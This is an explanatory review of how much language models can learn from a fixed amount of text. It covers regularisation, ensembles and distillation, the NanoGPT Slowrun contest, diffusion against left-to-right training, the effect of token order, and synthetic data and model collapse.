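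An ensemble of three models with 300 million parameters each reached a lower loss than 3.43, the value that the regularised recipe approaches as a single model grows without limit. As more members are added, the ensemble's loss approaches an estimated 3.34. Training each member for twice as many epochs with half the weight decay lowered that estimate to 3.27. These settings make each member overfit more and do worse alone, but the members make different mistakes, so much of the harm averages out.

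Finally, Kim and colleagues increased both the number of models in an ensemble and the size of each model. They trained ensembles of up to five models at four model sizes, estimated the limit for each size as more models are added, and then extrapolated those four limits to unlimited model size.

| Recipe on 200 million tokens | Best or limiting loss | Data efficiency multiplier at the limit | Multiplier of the best models actually trained |
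|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 3.75 | 1 | 1 |
| Strong weight decay, unlimited model size | 3.43 | 2.29 | 2.09 |
| Strong weight decay, unlimited model size and ensemble | 3.17 | 5.17 | 3.75 |

The multiplier of 5.17 depends on two extrapolations, one built on the other. The 3.75 in the last column is safer because it comes from a real ensemble of five models with 1.4 billion parameters each and needs neither extrapolation. It matches the standard recipe's loss by coincidence. Premise 4 is false for the standard recipe at this scale, since other algorithms learned much more from the same tokens.

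### Putting the gain into one small model

An ensemble of eight models takes eight times as much computation to run as a single member. Distillation, which trains one model on the outputs of another, avoids most of that extra computation. Kim and colleagues had eight models, each with 300 million parameters, write new text. They then trained a fresh model of the same size on a mixture of one part real text to nine parts generated text.

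The ensemble had a loss of 3.32, compared with 3.57 for the best single 300-million-parameter model. The student model reached 3.36, which keeps 83% of the ensemble's advantage. Its loss was also lower than the estimated limit for a single model of unlimited size trained with strong weight decay. A 300-million-parameter model could therefore represent the better solution, but training directly on the 200 million tokens had not found it.

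Self-distillation worked too, which is more surprising. Here the teacher was a single model with 300 million parameters and a loss of 3.71, and the student had the same size and architecture. After training on equal parts of real text and the teacher's text, the student's loss was 3.44. When it saw only the teacher's text, for the same total number of tokens, its loss was 4.07, worse than the teacher's. (Repeated training on model outputs can make models steadily worse, an effect that researchers call model collapse.)

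The student that beat its teacher was also trained on the original text, so it was limited by the information in the dataset rather than by the information in the teacher. The teacher had used only part of what the dataset contained. The result is therefore consistent with the data processing inequality, which, as Kim and colleagues remark, seems to rule out a student that beats its teacher. The student trained without the original text could learn about it only through the teacher, and it did worse.

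Mandal and colleagues describe one way a teacher can help without adding information. The dataset might contain the sentence "She ordered a cup of tea". Ordinary training on this sentence treats "coffee" and "gravel" as equally wrong choices for the last word. A teacher trained on many similar sentences gives "coffee" a high probability and "gravel" almost none, so a student that learns from these probabilities learns from a single sentence that "coffee" is plausible and "gravel" is not. The knowledge about coffee was already in the dataset, spread over other sentences.

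### A test on mathematics

Kim and colleagues also tried their methods on a model of practical size, a 3-billion-parameter version of Llama 3. Other researchers had made this model better at mathematics by training it further on 73 billion tokens of mathematical web text. Kim and colleagues used only 4 billion of those tokens.

| Training after the original model | Average score on three mathematics tests |
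|---|---|
| None | 24.3% |
| 4 billion tokens, original settings | 30.6% |
| 4 billion tokens, smaller batches | 34.5% |
| 4 billion tokens, smaller batches, several epochs | 35.8% |
| The same, ensemble of eight | 40.6% |
| 73 billion tokens, original settings | 39.2% |

The ensemble beat the model that had trained on all 73 billion tokens, and Kim and colleagues report a data efficiency multiplier of 17.5. The comparison favours the ensemble, because the 73-billion-token run did not use smaller batches. With smaller batches, the training algorithm adjusts the parameters more often for the same amount of text, and this change alone added 3.9 points. It would probably have raised the 73-billion-token run's score too, which would have lowered the multiplier. Strong weight decay did not help in this test, so the best recipe for a new model may not suit one that has already learned from trillions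 of tokens.

### What a multiplier is worth

A data efficiency multiplier of 5.17 sounds like a large improvement, but it removes only about a third of the reducible loss. Suppose the reducible loss of the reference method falls with the amount of text as B/D^β. A method with multiplier m does as well on D tokens as the reference method does on m × D, so its reducible loss is

B/(mD)^β = m^(−β) × B/D^β

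It therefore removes a share 1 − m^(−β) of the reducible loss. Kim and colleagues repeated their experiments with 400 million, 800 million and 1.6 billion tokens, and fitted an exponent β between 0.23 and 0.24 to each recipe. With m = 5.17 and β = 0.235, m^(−β) is 0.68, so it removes 32% of the reducible loss.

Comparing the losses directly gives nearly the same result. The fits put the entropy of text at roughly 1.9 nats, so the standard recipe has 3.75 − 1.9 = 1.85 nats of reducible loss. The best recipe has 3.17 − 1.9 = 1.27 nats, or 69% as much.

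Halving the reducible loss takes a multiplier of 2^(1/0.235), or about 19, and removing 90% of it takes about 18,000. A large multiplier can therefore produce only a modest reduction in loss. The same arithmetic applies to collecting more text, so a modest reduction does not show that the algorithms are near their limit. A developer who kept the old method but gathered 5.17 times as much data would also remove about a third of the reducible loss.

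The reducible loss also overstates how much can still be gained from 200 million tokens. It measures the distance to a perfect predictor, which would match the true distribution of human text. Even the Bayes-optimal predictor with the best available prior could not fully infer that distribution from so little text. Its loss is somewhere between 1.9 and 3.17, but the exact value is unknown.

### A better formula with a very different floor

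The figure of one third also depends on where the floor is. In June 2026, Xu and colleagues trained models of five sizes on four amounts of text, from 100 to 400 million tokens, with strong weight decay throughout. Extra text helped large models more than small ones, which the Chinchilla law cannot represent because it simply adds its two penalties. Xu and colleagues proposed a law in which the penalties interact, and called it SoftQ (U is the number of unique tokens):

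L(N, U) = E + (A/N^ρ + B/U^(ρ/(1+α)))^(α/ρ)

The form resembles Videau and colleagues' correction to the Chinchilla law. ρ controls how sharply the limit on performance shifts from the model to the data. Xu and colleagues fitted several laws to the three smaller datasets and used them to predict the losses on the largest. The typical error was 0.006 nats for SoftQ and 0.031 for the Chinchilla form. SoftQ also fitted Kim and colleagues' measurements much better.

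For an unlimited model, with U in billions of tokens, the fitted law becomes

L(U) = 0.306 + 2.249/U^0.125

Here the loss floor is 0.306 nats, compared with Kim and colleagues' 1.9, and the exponent is about half of theirs. The lower floor leaves more reducible loss, and the smaller exponent means that the same multiplier removes a smaller share of it.

| Data efficiency multiplier | Share of reducible loss removed, exponent 0.235 | Share removed, exponent 0.125 |
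|---|---|---|
| 2.29 | 18% | 10% |
| 5.17 | 32% | 19% |
| 19 | 50% | 31% |
| 256 | 73% | 50% |
| 18,000 | 90% | 71% |

Both teams used web text from the same collection, and differences in their set-ups are unlikely to explain such a gap between the floors. More likely, neither experiment reached losses low enough to locate the floor. At a trillion tokens the SoftQ formula gives a loss of 1.25 nats, well below the floor in Kim and colleagues' fits. A formula that predicts losses very well within an experiment's range can still be useless for estimating the entropy of text.

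### Hiding some of the words

Xu and colleagues also found a gain beyond strong weight decay. They borrowed an idea from diffusion language models, which learn by filling in hidden words. For each passage x, they made a damaged copy x̃ by hiding a random share of the tokens, between none and half, and trained the model to predict the next token in both versions:

Loss = L(x) + 0.4 × L(x̃)

A model can memorise a training passage by relying on accidental details, such as a rare name just before the word it has to predict. Sometimes hiding that name forces the model to use more general clues. Each training step then requires more computation, but the finished model generates text in the ordinary way and takes no longer to run.

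On 100 million tokens, the method lowered the average loss of a 1.4-billion-parameter model from 3.347 to 3.317. It lowered the loss at all five model sizes and with every random seed, but by an average of only 0.006 for the smallest model. Xu and colleagues estimate that the regularised recipe would need about 1.3 times as much text to match the method. The method also lowered the loss on computer code, with settings tuned only on ordinary text.

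Their most striking test result, a rise in accuracy from 45% to 55% on a set of yes-or-no questions, is less impressive than it looks because guessing would score about 50%. The first model was below chance and the second was only a little above it.

### The NanoGPT Slowrun

Entrants in a public contest have since reached a much lower held-out loss by training on a fixed text. The research group Q Labs (2026) started the contest, called the NanoGPT Slowrun, in February 2026. Everyone trains on the same 100 million tokens of web text, and the entry with the lowest held-out loss wins. The name plays on earlier contests that rewarded speed. The main track has almost no limit on computation, and others are limited to 15 minutes, one hour or two hours on a single eight-chip machine.

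The first entry in the main track was a single model with 2.7 billion parameters and strong weight decay, which reached a loss of 3.402. A day later, an ensemble of eight such models reached 3.264. Changes to the architecture and longer training lowered the loss to 3.166, and it fell to 3.126 when each new model also learned from the previous one. By 19 March it was 3.045, and Q Labs' *NanoGPT Slowrun* (2026) announced a tenfold gain in data efficiency, because an ensemble with 18 billion parameters in total had matched an ordinary model trained on a billion tokens. Part of the last improvement came from looping, in which the model runs some of its middle layers several times before producing an output, adding computation but no parameters.

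The one-hour track is more informative about algorithms, because it limits computation as well as text. Between 26 February and 26 April, 19 successive improvements lowered the loss from 3.402 to 3.195 nats. None was larger than 0.027 nats, and most changed a detail of the architecture, the averaging of parameters or the training schedule. Progress slowed, with the loss falling by 0.132 nats in the first 18 days and 0.075 in the remaining 41. But it had not stopped by the end. The last entry, which adjusted the weight decay and learning rate schedules, lowered the loss by 0.009 nats, nearly as much as the previous two combined.

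Contestants compare their entries on the same held-out text, so some of the progress may come from choosing methods that happen to suit it. But twenty records can reveal only a little about that text, and the total gain is large, so this probably explains only a small part of it.

### Many models from a few training runs

In June 2026, Mandal and colleagues, most of them at Q Labs, published q0, a method for building an ensemble with less computation. The usual method is to train each member from scratch, but q0 collects many members from each training run. In each cycle, the learning rate starts high and falls over two epochs, and then the program saves a copy of the model, called a snapshot. The learning rate then jumps back up, which pushes the model towards a different solution. Weight decay rises as the learning rate falls, and is strongest just before each snapshot.

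After the first eight cycles, each new snapshot also learns from the one before it:

Loss = (1 − a) × (loss on the real text) + a × T² × KL(previous snapshot ‖ new snapshot)

KL measures how far the new model's probabilities are from the old one's, a is 0.45, and T = 1.2 slightly evens out both sets of probabilities before the comparison. When Mandal and colleagues removed the KL term, the final loss rose from 3.003 to 3.028.

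In the last step, the program fits a weight for each snapshot on about 132,000 tokens that no snapshot has trained on, so q0 uses about 0.1% more than the 100 million tokens. When the program had to choose eight snapshots, only two of its choices were among the eight with the lowest individual losses. The other six were worse alone but corrected mistakes that the rest had in common.

With 256 epochs in total, q0 reached a loss of 3.003. Eight separately trained models with the same total reached 3.048, which q0 had matched after about 56 epochs. Increasing q0's total to 960 epochs, nearly four times as much computation, lowered its loss by only another 0.016 nats, to 2.987. Mandal and colleagues report a data efficiency multiplier of 12.9 for the 960-epoch result.

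### How the reference model affects the multiplier

The Slowrun multipliers are larger than Kim and colleagues' mainly because the reference model is weaker. Both the tenfold gain and the 12.9 multiplier are measured against Nanochat, a simple public training program, after a single pass over its text. Mandal and colleagues report Nanochat's loss for datasets from 100 million to 2 billion tokens, and their own model's loss after one and four ordinary passes. Interpolating between Nanochat's losses gives a multiplier for each stage.

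| Training on 100 million tokens | Held-out loss | Multiplier compared with Nanochat |
|---|---|---|
| Nanochat, one pass | 4.732 | 1 |
| Mandal and colleagues' model, one pass | 3.802 | 2.3 |
| The same model, four passes | 3.365 | 4.0 |
| Eight models averaged, 32 passes each | 3.048 | 10.0 |
| q0, 256 passes in total | 3.003 | 12.0 |
| q0, 960 passes in total | 2.987 | 12.9 |

A better architecture and optimiser give a multiplier of 2.3 before the model repeats any text. Making four ordinary passes over the text raises the multiplier to 4. If that multiplier stayed at 4 on larger datasets, q0's multiplier relative to a four-pass recipe would be 12.9/4, or about 3.2.

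A single pass over a small dataset is a poor test of how much a model can learn from it, because the training algorithm makes too few adjustments. In Xu and colleagues' experiments, a 1.4-billion-parameter model trained on 100 million tokens had a loss of 5.30 after one pass and 3.34 with their regularised recipe. Nanochat's loss drops by 0.85 nats when its training text doubles from 100 to 200 million tokens, but by only 0.15 when it doubles from 1 to 2 billion. Much of the first drop probably comes from the extra training steps.

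Kim and colleagues' reference is stronger because they tuned its size, learning rate and number of epochs. Its main weakness is that it uses the usual weight decay. Against the regularised recipe, adding ensembles gives a multiplier of 5.17/2.29, or about 2.3. Xu and colleagues' multiplier of 1.3 is modest partly because their reference already had strong weight decay.

Multipliers based on test scores are also sensitive to small changes in accuracy. Mandal and colleagues report a multiplier of 16 for q0's average accuracy on three question-answering tests. Nanochat's accuracy rises so slowly with more text that the multiplier would be about 13 if q0's accuracy were one percentage point lower, and about 19 if it were one point higher.

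The largest multipliers come from outside language. *Towards Universal Data-Efficient Pretraining* (Satheesh, Mandal and colleagues, 2026) applied a similar recipe to written descriptions of molecules, DNA and crystals. A single training run matched models trained on up to 56 times as much data for molecules and 24 times as much for DNA and crystals. The comparison models used established recipes from each field, so these figures again depend partly on how well those recipes use repeated data. Still, the result shows that the benefit extends beyond web text.

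### From millions of tokens to trillions

Leading models train on trillions of tokens, and it is unclear how much of the gain would remain at that scale. Kim and colleagues' largest dataset for training from scratch had 1.6 billion. Across their four dataset sizes the multiplier stayed a little over 5, and they predict from their fits that it will stay there. They also argue on theoretical grounds that if every recipe would become a perfect predictor with unlimited text and computation, all recipes have the same floor, the entropy of text. If their exponents are also equal, the multiplier is the same for every amount of text.

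However, the fitted floors differ slightly, ranging from 1.89 to 1.96 nats. At 200 million tokens, where the better recipe gains 0.58 nats, a difference of 0.07 hardly matters. At a trillion tokens, the same formula leaves the standard recipe with only about 0.25 nats of reducible loss, so a gain of a third of that would be about 0.08. An error of 0.07 in the difference between the floors could then eliminate nearly all of the gain or almost double it, so the multiplier could be anywhere from about 1.2 to about 50.

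Computation is the other obstacle. The best ensemble that Kim and colleagues trained had five models, each with seven parameters for every token of text. For a trillion tokens, each model would need 7 trillion parameters. Training all five for 16 passes over the text would take about 11,000 times as much computation as training one model of the size given by the Chinchilla law for a single pass. If developers increased their computation fivefold every year, they would need almost six years to increase it that much.

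Vegesna, Baron and colleagues (2026), in *Quadrillion-parameter transformers and how to train them*, argue that models should eventually become even larger. Their scaling law, published in November, adds two terms to the Chinchilla law. For R passes over U unique tokens and an ensemble of M models, it is

L = E + A/N^α + B/(UR)^β + P(R − 1)^δ (N/U^γ)^κ − F/(N^ν U^ε R^ρ) × (1 − 1/M)^μ

The fourth term is the harm from overfitting. It is zero for a single pass, grows with more passes or a larger model, and shrinks with more text. The last term is the benefit of an ensemble, which is zero for a single model. For 5 trillion tokens and 10^29 arithmetic operations, the best ensemble under the law has nearly 2 quadrillion parameters in total, about 7,000 times as many as under the Chinchilla law. The 10^29 operations are enough to train this ensemble for about two passes.

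Vegesna and colleagues report that their rule for setting weight decay and other options still worked well with 16 times the computation used to fit it. The recommendation for 5 trillion tokens requires a far longer extrapolation. Q Labs itself says that how the Slowrun's methods behave on larger datasets is an open question. An experiment with 100 billion tokens would help to answer it, because Kim and colleagues' fits predict a gain of about 0.14 nats at that size, twice the difference between their floors.

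## Changing what the model predicts and in what order

Kim and colleagues, like most Slowrun contestants, trained models in the usual way, to read from left to right and predict each token from the ones before it. A developer can also use the same text differently, by hiding words in the middle of a passage and having the model predict them, or by rearranging the parts of a document. Neither change adds information about the world, but both can affect how much a model learns.

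### Restoring hidden words

Researchers call a left-to-right model autoregressive. A masked diffusion model instead learns by restoring missing words. For each passage, the training program picks a random share r between 0 and 1 and hides each token with probability r. The model then predicts the hidden tokens from the visible ones on both sides, and its loss on the passage is

Loss = −E[(1/r) Σ ln p(hidden token | visible tokens)]

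The sum runs over the hidden tokens, and E is the average over the random choices. Dividing by r keeps the copies with many hidden tokens from dominating. To write new text, the model starts with all positions hidden and fills them in over several steps.

The six-word sentence "She ordered a cup of tea" gives a left-to-right model six prediction tasks, one for each word. With masking, any of the six words can be the target, and each of the other five can be visible or hidden, which makes 6 × 2^5 = 192 tasks. A passage of n tokens gives n tasks with left-to-right prediction and n × 2^(n−1) with masking, so 20 tokens give 20 tasks or about 10 million. Many of the masking tasks are nearly the same, but some are of a kind that left-to-right training never includes, such as predicting "ordered" from the later words "a cup of tea".

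### When diffusion overtakes left-to-right training

In *Diffusion Beats Autoregressive in Data-Constrained Settings*, Prabhudesai, Wu and colleagues (2025) trained 100 diffusion models and 100 left-to-right models on 25, 50 or 100 million tokens of web text, for up to 800 epochs. With 100 million tokens, the left-to-right model was far ahead after one epoch, with a loss of 7.07 against 10.65. The best left-to-right model reached 3.71 after 50 epochs, and longer training led to overfitting. The best diffusion model reached 3.55 after 500 epochs. It also scored higher on eight of nine tests, including 68.7% against 58.1% on a set of science questions.

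To measure the value of repetition, Prabhudesai and colleagues used Muennighoff's formula, in which E passes over U unique tokens are worth D′ fresh tokens:

D′ = U + U × R × (1 − e^(−(E − 1)/R))

The constant R sets how quickly repetition loses its value. It was about 31 for left-to-right models and 494 for diffusion models. By this formula, 100 passes over a dataset are worth 31 fresh datasets of the same size to a left-to-right model and 91 to a diffusion model. The figure of 31 is probably too high, because the formula can't represent the harm from overfitting.

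Diffusion needs a lot of computation before it catches up. In the same experiments, the computation at which the two methods perform equally well grew in proportion to U^2.174, so doubling the text multiplied it by about 4.5. For 100 million tokens, the fitted curve gives about 5 × 10^19 arithmetic operations, roughly 16,000 times as many as one pass over the same text with a model sized by the Chinchilla rule. For a trillion tokens it gives about 2 × 10^28, about seven times what Kim and colleagues' best ensemble would need at that scale. The trillion-token estimate is extrapolated from datasets 10,000 times smaller, so it could be far off.

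Ni, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Diffusion Language Models are Super Data Learners*, found similar crossings with more text. They trained models with a billion parameters on 96 billion tokens in total, of which between 0.5 billion and 96 billion were unique. With up to about 1.5 billion unique tokens, diffusion overtook left-to-right training before the end of the run, and the crossing came later as the amount of unique text grew. With more unique text than that, left-to-right training was still ahead at the end. The crossing came earlier for larger models. A diffusion model trained on 0.5 billion unique tokens did about as well as a left-to-right model trained on 1.5 billion, a data efficiency multiplier of about 3.

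Ni and colleagues then trained a diffusion model for 480 epochs on a billion tokens. It scored 56% on HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most sensible continuation of a short text, and 33% on MMLU, a collection of exam questions. The left-to-right model scored 41% and 29%, and guessing would score 25% on both. In a larger experiment, they trained a diffusion model and a left-to-right model, each with 1.7 billion parameters, for about 150 epochs on 10 billion tokens, nearly all of them Python code. The diffusion model overtook the other here too, although on one pair of coding tests it did so only near the end of training.

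Ni and colleagues estimate that a diffusion model needs over 100 times as much training computation as a left-to-right model to reach its best performance. Most of this probably comes from the extra passes over the data. In *Autoregressive vs. Masked Diffusion Language Models*, Vicentino (2026) trained small models of both types for the same number of steps, and diffusion took only 4.7% longer. Generating text with a diffusion model can also take more computation. Ni and colleagues calculate that a diffusion model using one step per token needs 16 times as much computation as a left-to-right model to generate 16 tokens, and 4,700 times as much to generate 4,096.

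### Is it the objective or the regularisation?

Both 2025 comparisons used the usual weight decay of 0.1, which Kim and colleagues had found was about 30 times too weak for their largest models. The left-to-right models may therefore have lost because they had too little regularisation. Only the diffusion models were trained with random masking, which is a form of regularisation.

Both teams tested simpler explanations and got different results. Ni and colleagues hid some input tokens from a left-to-right model, and separately tried dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training. Each helped, but neither closed the gap. Prabhudesai and colleagues found no benefit from masking input tokens or from dropout in the model's attention layers, which combine information from different positions. They nearly closed the gap by training a left-to-right model on the text in 16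 token orders, the normal one and 15 random rearrangements. They concluded that diffusion models learn more because they are trained to predict tokens in many orders.

Gao, Luo and colleagues (2025) reached a different conclusion in *What Makes Diffusion Language Models Super Data Learners?*. They trained models with 0.6 billion parameters for 120 epochs on 3 billion tokens and averaged their scores on six tests. The plain left-to-right model scored 46.8 and the diffusion model 48.1. A left-to-right model with random tokens masked in its input, as in diffusion training, scored 48.0, so masking alone gave nearly all of the benefit. Ordinary regularisation raised the score further, to 50.0 with weight decay increased to 0.5 and to 51.3 with 10% dropout in the layers that process each token separately.

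This result shows that a left-to-right model can get a similar benefit with much less computation. It does not settle which method is better in the long run, because Prabhudesai and colleagues' best diffusion model needed 500 epochs, and Gao and colleagues' was still improving when they stopped training at 120.

In 2026, Xu and colleagues made the comparison with strong weight decay for both methods. They trained models of three sizes on 100 million tokens of web text, and the table gives the held-out losses.

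| Training method | 140 million parameters | 257 million | 664 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left-to-right, usual weight decay | 3.95 | 3.88 | 3.82 |
| Diffusion, usual weight decay | 3.65 | 3.60 | 3.68 |
| Left-to-right, strong weight decay | 3.47 | 3.42 | 3.37 |
| Diffusion, strong weight decay | 3.58 | 3.48 | 3.39 |

With the usual weight decay, diffusion did better than left-to-right training at every size, as in the earlier studies. With strong weight decay, left-to-right training did slightly better, and it needed only 16 or 32 epochs, while the diffusion runs lasted 500 or more. Xu and colleagues conclude that poor regularisation of the left-to-right models largely explains the earlier gap.

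The comparison may be somewhat unfair to diffusion. Its reported loss is only an upper limit on its true loss, and Xu and colleagues reused the weight decay they had tuned for left-to-right models. The lead of the left-to-right models also shrinks from 0.11 nats at the smallest size to 0.02 at the largest, so diffusion might do better at larger sizes still. Even so, the claim that diffusion extracts several times as much from the same text holds only against a weak baseline.

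Two quite different exercises reached nearly the same loss, which resembles Betker's observation that models trained on the same data converge. In the Slowrun results, however, ensembles trained on 100 million tokens reached a much lower loss than a single well-regularised model. This is evidence against the explanation that both exercises are close to the best loss possible with that much data.

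A developer can also combine the exercises. Samuel and Charpentier (2025), in *Dual-objective Language Models*, trained 50 models with 470 million parameters on a weighted sum of the two losses:

Loss = α × (left-to-right loss) + (1 − α) × (diffusion loss)

Each model processed 32 billion tokens in total, with up to 128 repetitions of a smaller dataset. Models trained only from left to right overfitted at about 32 repetitions or more, and adding diffusion prevented this. At 16 repetitions or fewer, a small share of diffusion made almost no difference to ordinary left-to-right performance, but it made the models much better at using words on both sides of a gap, better even than models trained only on diffusion. The finished model can write text from left to right without extra computation. Samuel and Charpentier used a weight decay of 0.1, so their results do not show how much the mixture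 would add to a well-regularised model. Xu and colleagues tested a masked-input method on top of strong weight decay and found it worth about 1.3 times as much text, which suggests a modest gain.

### The same chess games in two orders

The order in which information appears can matter even when the model always reads from left to right. Suppose each line of a file multiplies two randomly chosen primes, as in "83 × 97 = 8051". A model that has learned to multiply can predict every product. If the lines instead read "8051 = 83 × 97", the model has to find the factors, which is much harder when the primes are large.

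Finzi and colleagues tested the effect of order on records of chess games from Lichess. In one version of the dataset, each record gave the moves and then the final position of the pieces. In the other, the final position came first. If M is the moves and B is the final board, the chain rule gives the same Shannon information for both:

H(M, B) = H(M) + H(B | M) = H(B) + H(M | B)

The moves determine the board, so H(B | M) is zero. When the board comes first, a learner has to predict it without knowing the moves, which adds H(B) to the total surprise. With unlimited computation, knowing the board would reduce the surprise at the moves by the same amount. A learner with limited computation may get only part of that reduction. Finzi and colleagues prove that such a gap in total surprise between the two orders exists for learners limited to polynomial time, assuming suitable one-way functions,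 which are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse.

A model can work out the final board from the moves just by tracking the pieces. To work out the moves from the final board, it has to infer how the pieces could have got there, which Finzi and colleagues expected to require a better understanding of positions. They trained models with 1 million to 160 million parameters on 5 billion tokens of each version and measured the results with their stricter teacher-and-student method. The board-first version had higher time-bounded entropy, meaning it was harder to predict, and higher epiplexity (the amount of structure that a limited learner can extract). With small compute budgets, these differences disappeared, probably because the models learned only surface patterns that both versions share.

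To see whether the extra structure was useful, the researchers took a 10-million-parameter model trained on each version and trained it further on two new tasks, with 50,000 examples of each. The two models did about equally well at finding the best moves in chess puzzles with difficulty ratings above 2000. The board-first model was significantly more accurate at judging which side was ahead and by how much, which meant sorting positions into nine classes based on the chess engine Stockfish's evaluations.

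Part of that advantage may come from the format. The evaluation task starts with a written board, and only the board-first model had practised reading a board and predicting what follows. But the puzzles are written as sequences of moves, which should have favoured the moves-first model, and the board-first model still matched it. Giving both models equal practice with each format would show more clearly how much of the advantage comes from a better understanding of chess.

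### Why a lower loss may not mean more learning

The board-first model had a higher loss than the moves-first model but learned at least as much that was useful on other tasks. Loss measures how unpredictable the data remain to a model, and an easier prediction task lowers it without teaching the model more. For example, Finzi and colleagues note that language models predict English better from left to right than in reverse, but this alone does not show that they learn more about the world from left-to-right training. Held-out loss is a fair way to compare methods that predict the same text in the same order. When either changes, researchers also need to test what the models can do.

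Even with one exercise, a model's abilities can improve while its loss gets worse. Ni and colleagues trained a left-to-right model for 64 epochs on 1.5 billion tokens. Its held-out loss began to rise, the usual sign of overfitting, but its scores on multiple-choice tests kept improving. These tests depend only on whether the model gives the right answer a higher probability than the wrong ones. Suppose its loss on the right answer rises from 2.0 to 2.3 nats, while its loss on a typical wrong answer rises from 2.5 to 3.2. The model has become worse at predicting both answers, but the gap between them has grown from 0.5 to 0.9 nats, so it will choose correctly more often. Ni and colleagues found that this gap widened throughout training. A developer who stops when held-out loss starts to rise may therefore stop while the model is still getting better at answering questions.

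## Synthetic data made from the same dataset

A developer who has run out of text can have a model write more. Synthetic data is training data produced by a program or model instead of by people or the world. If the model learned only from the original dataset, the dataset is still fixed in the strict sense, and by the data processing inequality the new text adds no information about the world. Even so, several teams have trained better models by adding such text.

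### Why copying a sample does not enlarge it

Suppose a coin lands heads 54 times in 100 tosses. A statistician draws 10,000 new "tosses" at random from that record, putting each one back after drawing it (the bootstrap). About 54% of the new tosses will be heads. The usual formula gives a standard error of 0.005 for 10,000 tosses, but the estimate of the coin's probability of heads is still typically off by 0.05, because the new tosses reproduce the chance error in the original 100.

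Dale, Rodu and Baiocchi (2026), in *Synthetic Data, Information, and Prior Knowledge*, prove that this holds for any method of generating data from a sample. Their proof uses Fisher information, which measures how sharply the probability of the data depends on the unknown quantity θ:

I(θ) = E[(d/dθ ln p(data | θ))²]

For 100 tosses of a fair coin, this is 100/(0.5 × 0.5), or 400. The Cramér–Rao inequality puts the lowest possible standard error at 1/√400, the same 0.05 as before. Now let X be the real sample and S a synthetic one made from it. Their joint probability is

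p(X, S | θ) = p(X | θ) × p(S | X)

The generator uses X but not θ, so the second factor does not depend on θ and adds nothing to the derivative. The real and synthetic samples together therefore have exactly the same Fisher information as the real sample alone. The synthetic sample alone has at most that much, and often less. For example, an estimate made from 100 of the bootstrapped tosses alone will typically be off by about 0.07.

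Dale and colleagues still consider synthetic data useful as a way to build prior knowledge into a model. For example, if someone knows that the record-keeper leaves out every second head, and the record shows 27 heads and 46 tails, adding 27 synthetic heads corrects the estimated chance of heads from 37% to 54%. The improvement comes from knowing about the omissions, and the synthetic heads are a convenient way to use that knowledge.

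In a chemistry experiment, synthetic data improved estimates, but only up to a limit. In *Synthetic Stochastic Time Series from Generative Models*, Huang, Harris and colleagues (2026) estimated how an energy difference in a molecular system fluctuates over time, which normally takes long, computationally intensive simulations. They trained a generative model on 0.1 nanoseconds of simulation and used it to generate more data. The resulting estimates were about as accurate as those from 0.25 to 0.50 nanoseconds of direct simulation, a data efficiency multiplier of 2.5 to 5. As they generated more data, the error fell to a floor that depended on the original data and the model. This is consistent with the theorem, which limits the best possible estimate from the original data, because simple averaging can be much less accurate than that best estimate. The generative model probably helped by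 favouring smooth, regular fluctuations.

### Model collapse

Generated data can also make models worse. If one sentence in a dataset of 1,000 mentions a certain village, a model that learns the frequencies perfectly will mention the village in one sentence out of 1,000, on average. If the developer then trains a second model only on 1,000 sentences written by the first, there is a 37% chance (0.999^1000) that none of them mentions the village. In that case, the second model never learns that the village exists, and neither does any later model trained the same way.

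There is about a 73% chance that the village has disappeared after five rounds, and an 84% chance after ten. A subject that appears in 100 of the original sentences will almost certainly survive all ten. Rare content therefore disappears first and the text becomes increasingly uniform, which is called model collapse. Real models collapse faster than this ideal one because each also adds its own errors, which the next model learns.

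Shumailov and colleagues showed the effect in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (2024). They trained a small language model on Wikipedia articles, had it write a replacement dataset, trained the next model on that, and repeated the process. The models got steadily worse at predicting real text. When the researchers kept a random tenth of the original data in each round, the decline was much smaller.

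Gerstgrasser and colleagues, in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024), studied what happens when developers keep all the real data and add each model's output to it. The coin shows why this matters. Suppose each model estimates θ from its training data and then generates 100 tosses. If each batch replaces the last, the errors add up, and by the tenth model the typical error has grown from 0.05 to about 0.155. If the batches accumulate, each new one is a smaller share of the total and does less harm. The squared error then grows by a factor of at most

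1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + 1/16 + … = π²/6 ≈ 1.64

so the typical error never exceeds about 0.064, however many rounds there are. Gerstgrasser and colleagues proved a bound with the same factor for linear regression. In their experiments with small language models, accumulating the data also prevented collapse.

Accumulation is much closer to what developers do, since they have no reason to delete their real text. Keeping the real text also mattered in the self-distillation results, where the student beat its teacher only when it trained on that text too. But doing so only limits the harm from synthetic data. In the coin example, the first estimate is still the best one, so a gain from synthetic text needs another explanation.

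### Generators that have read other text

One possible explanation is that the generator adds information the dataset does not contain. In early 2024, Pratyush Maini and colleagues used the language model Mistral-7B to rephrase web documents in four styles, then trained models with 350 million and 1.3 billion parameters on the original and rephrased text together. These models did better on tests than models trained on the originals alone. But Kotha, Schmidt and Hashimoto (2025) point out in *Self-Improvement via Synthetic Data Augmentation* that Mistral-7B was more capable than the smaller models, which may simply have learned from it. Mistral-7B had also been trained on a great deal of text that was not in their dataset.

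Ordinary processing can only lose information, but a pretrained generator adds its own. Gan and Liu (2024) account for this in *Towards a Theoretical Understanding of Synthetic Data in LLM Post-Training*, where the benefit of the synthetic data depends on how much information the generator adds. An experiment with such a generator can be very useful to a developer, but its dataset is fixed only in the loose sense.

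In *Rewriting Scaling Laws for Synthetic Data with Compute and Data Constraints*, Roberts, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) trained 22-billion-parameter models on educational web pages, in one case with 32% of the text replaced by rewrites from SmolLM2. SmolLM2 is a small model that had itself trained on 11 trillion tokens, including a lot of computer code. Across 16 kinds of writing, the rewrites lowered the loss most on programming languages, from 1.106 to 0.694 bits per byte, which accounts for a third of the average improvement. On Wikipedia, they lowered it only from 0.726 to 0.716. The most likely reason for the difference is that SmolLM2 had seen code that the web pages lacked. The new model still had a lower loss than SmolLM2 on 10 of the 16 kinds of writing, after about a tenth as much training computation.

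Outside information can enter synthetic data even when researchers try to keep it out. In *Generating Pretraining Tokens from Organic Data for Data-Bound Scaling*, Yu and Xiong (2026) trained generators to rewrite documents faithfully, rewarding good writing, agreement with the source, and usefulness to the model being trained on the text. With 0.8 to 4 billion tokens of real text, simple repetition matched the test results from a certain amount of fresh text, and their method matched the results from 3.4 to 5.2 times that amount. They describe the rewrites as adding no external information. But the generators started from a pretrained model, OLMo2-1B-Instruct, other pretrained models judged the rewrites, and the researchers measured usefulness with a separate collection of instructions. Even a generator that adds no facts relies on information about which phrases mean the same thing, and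 these generators had learned that from other text.

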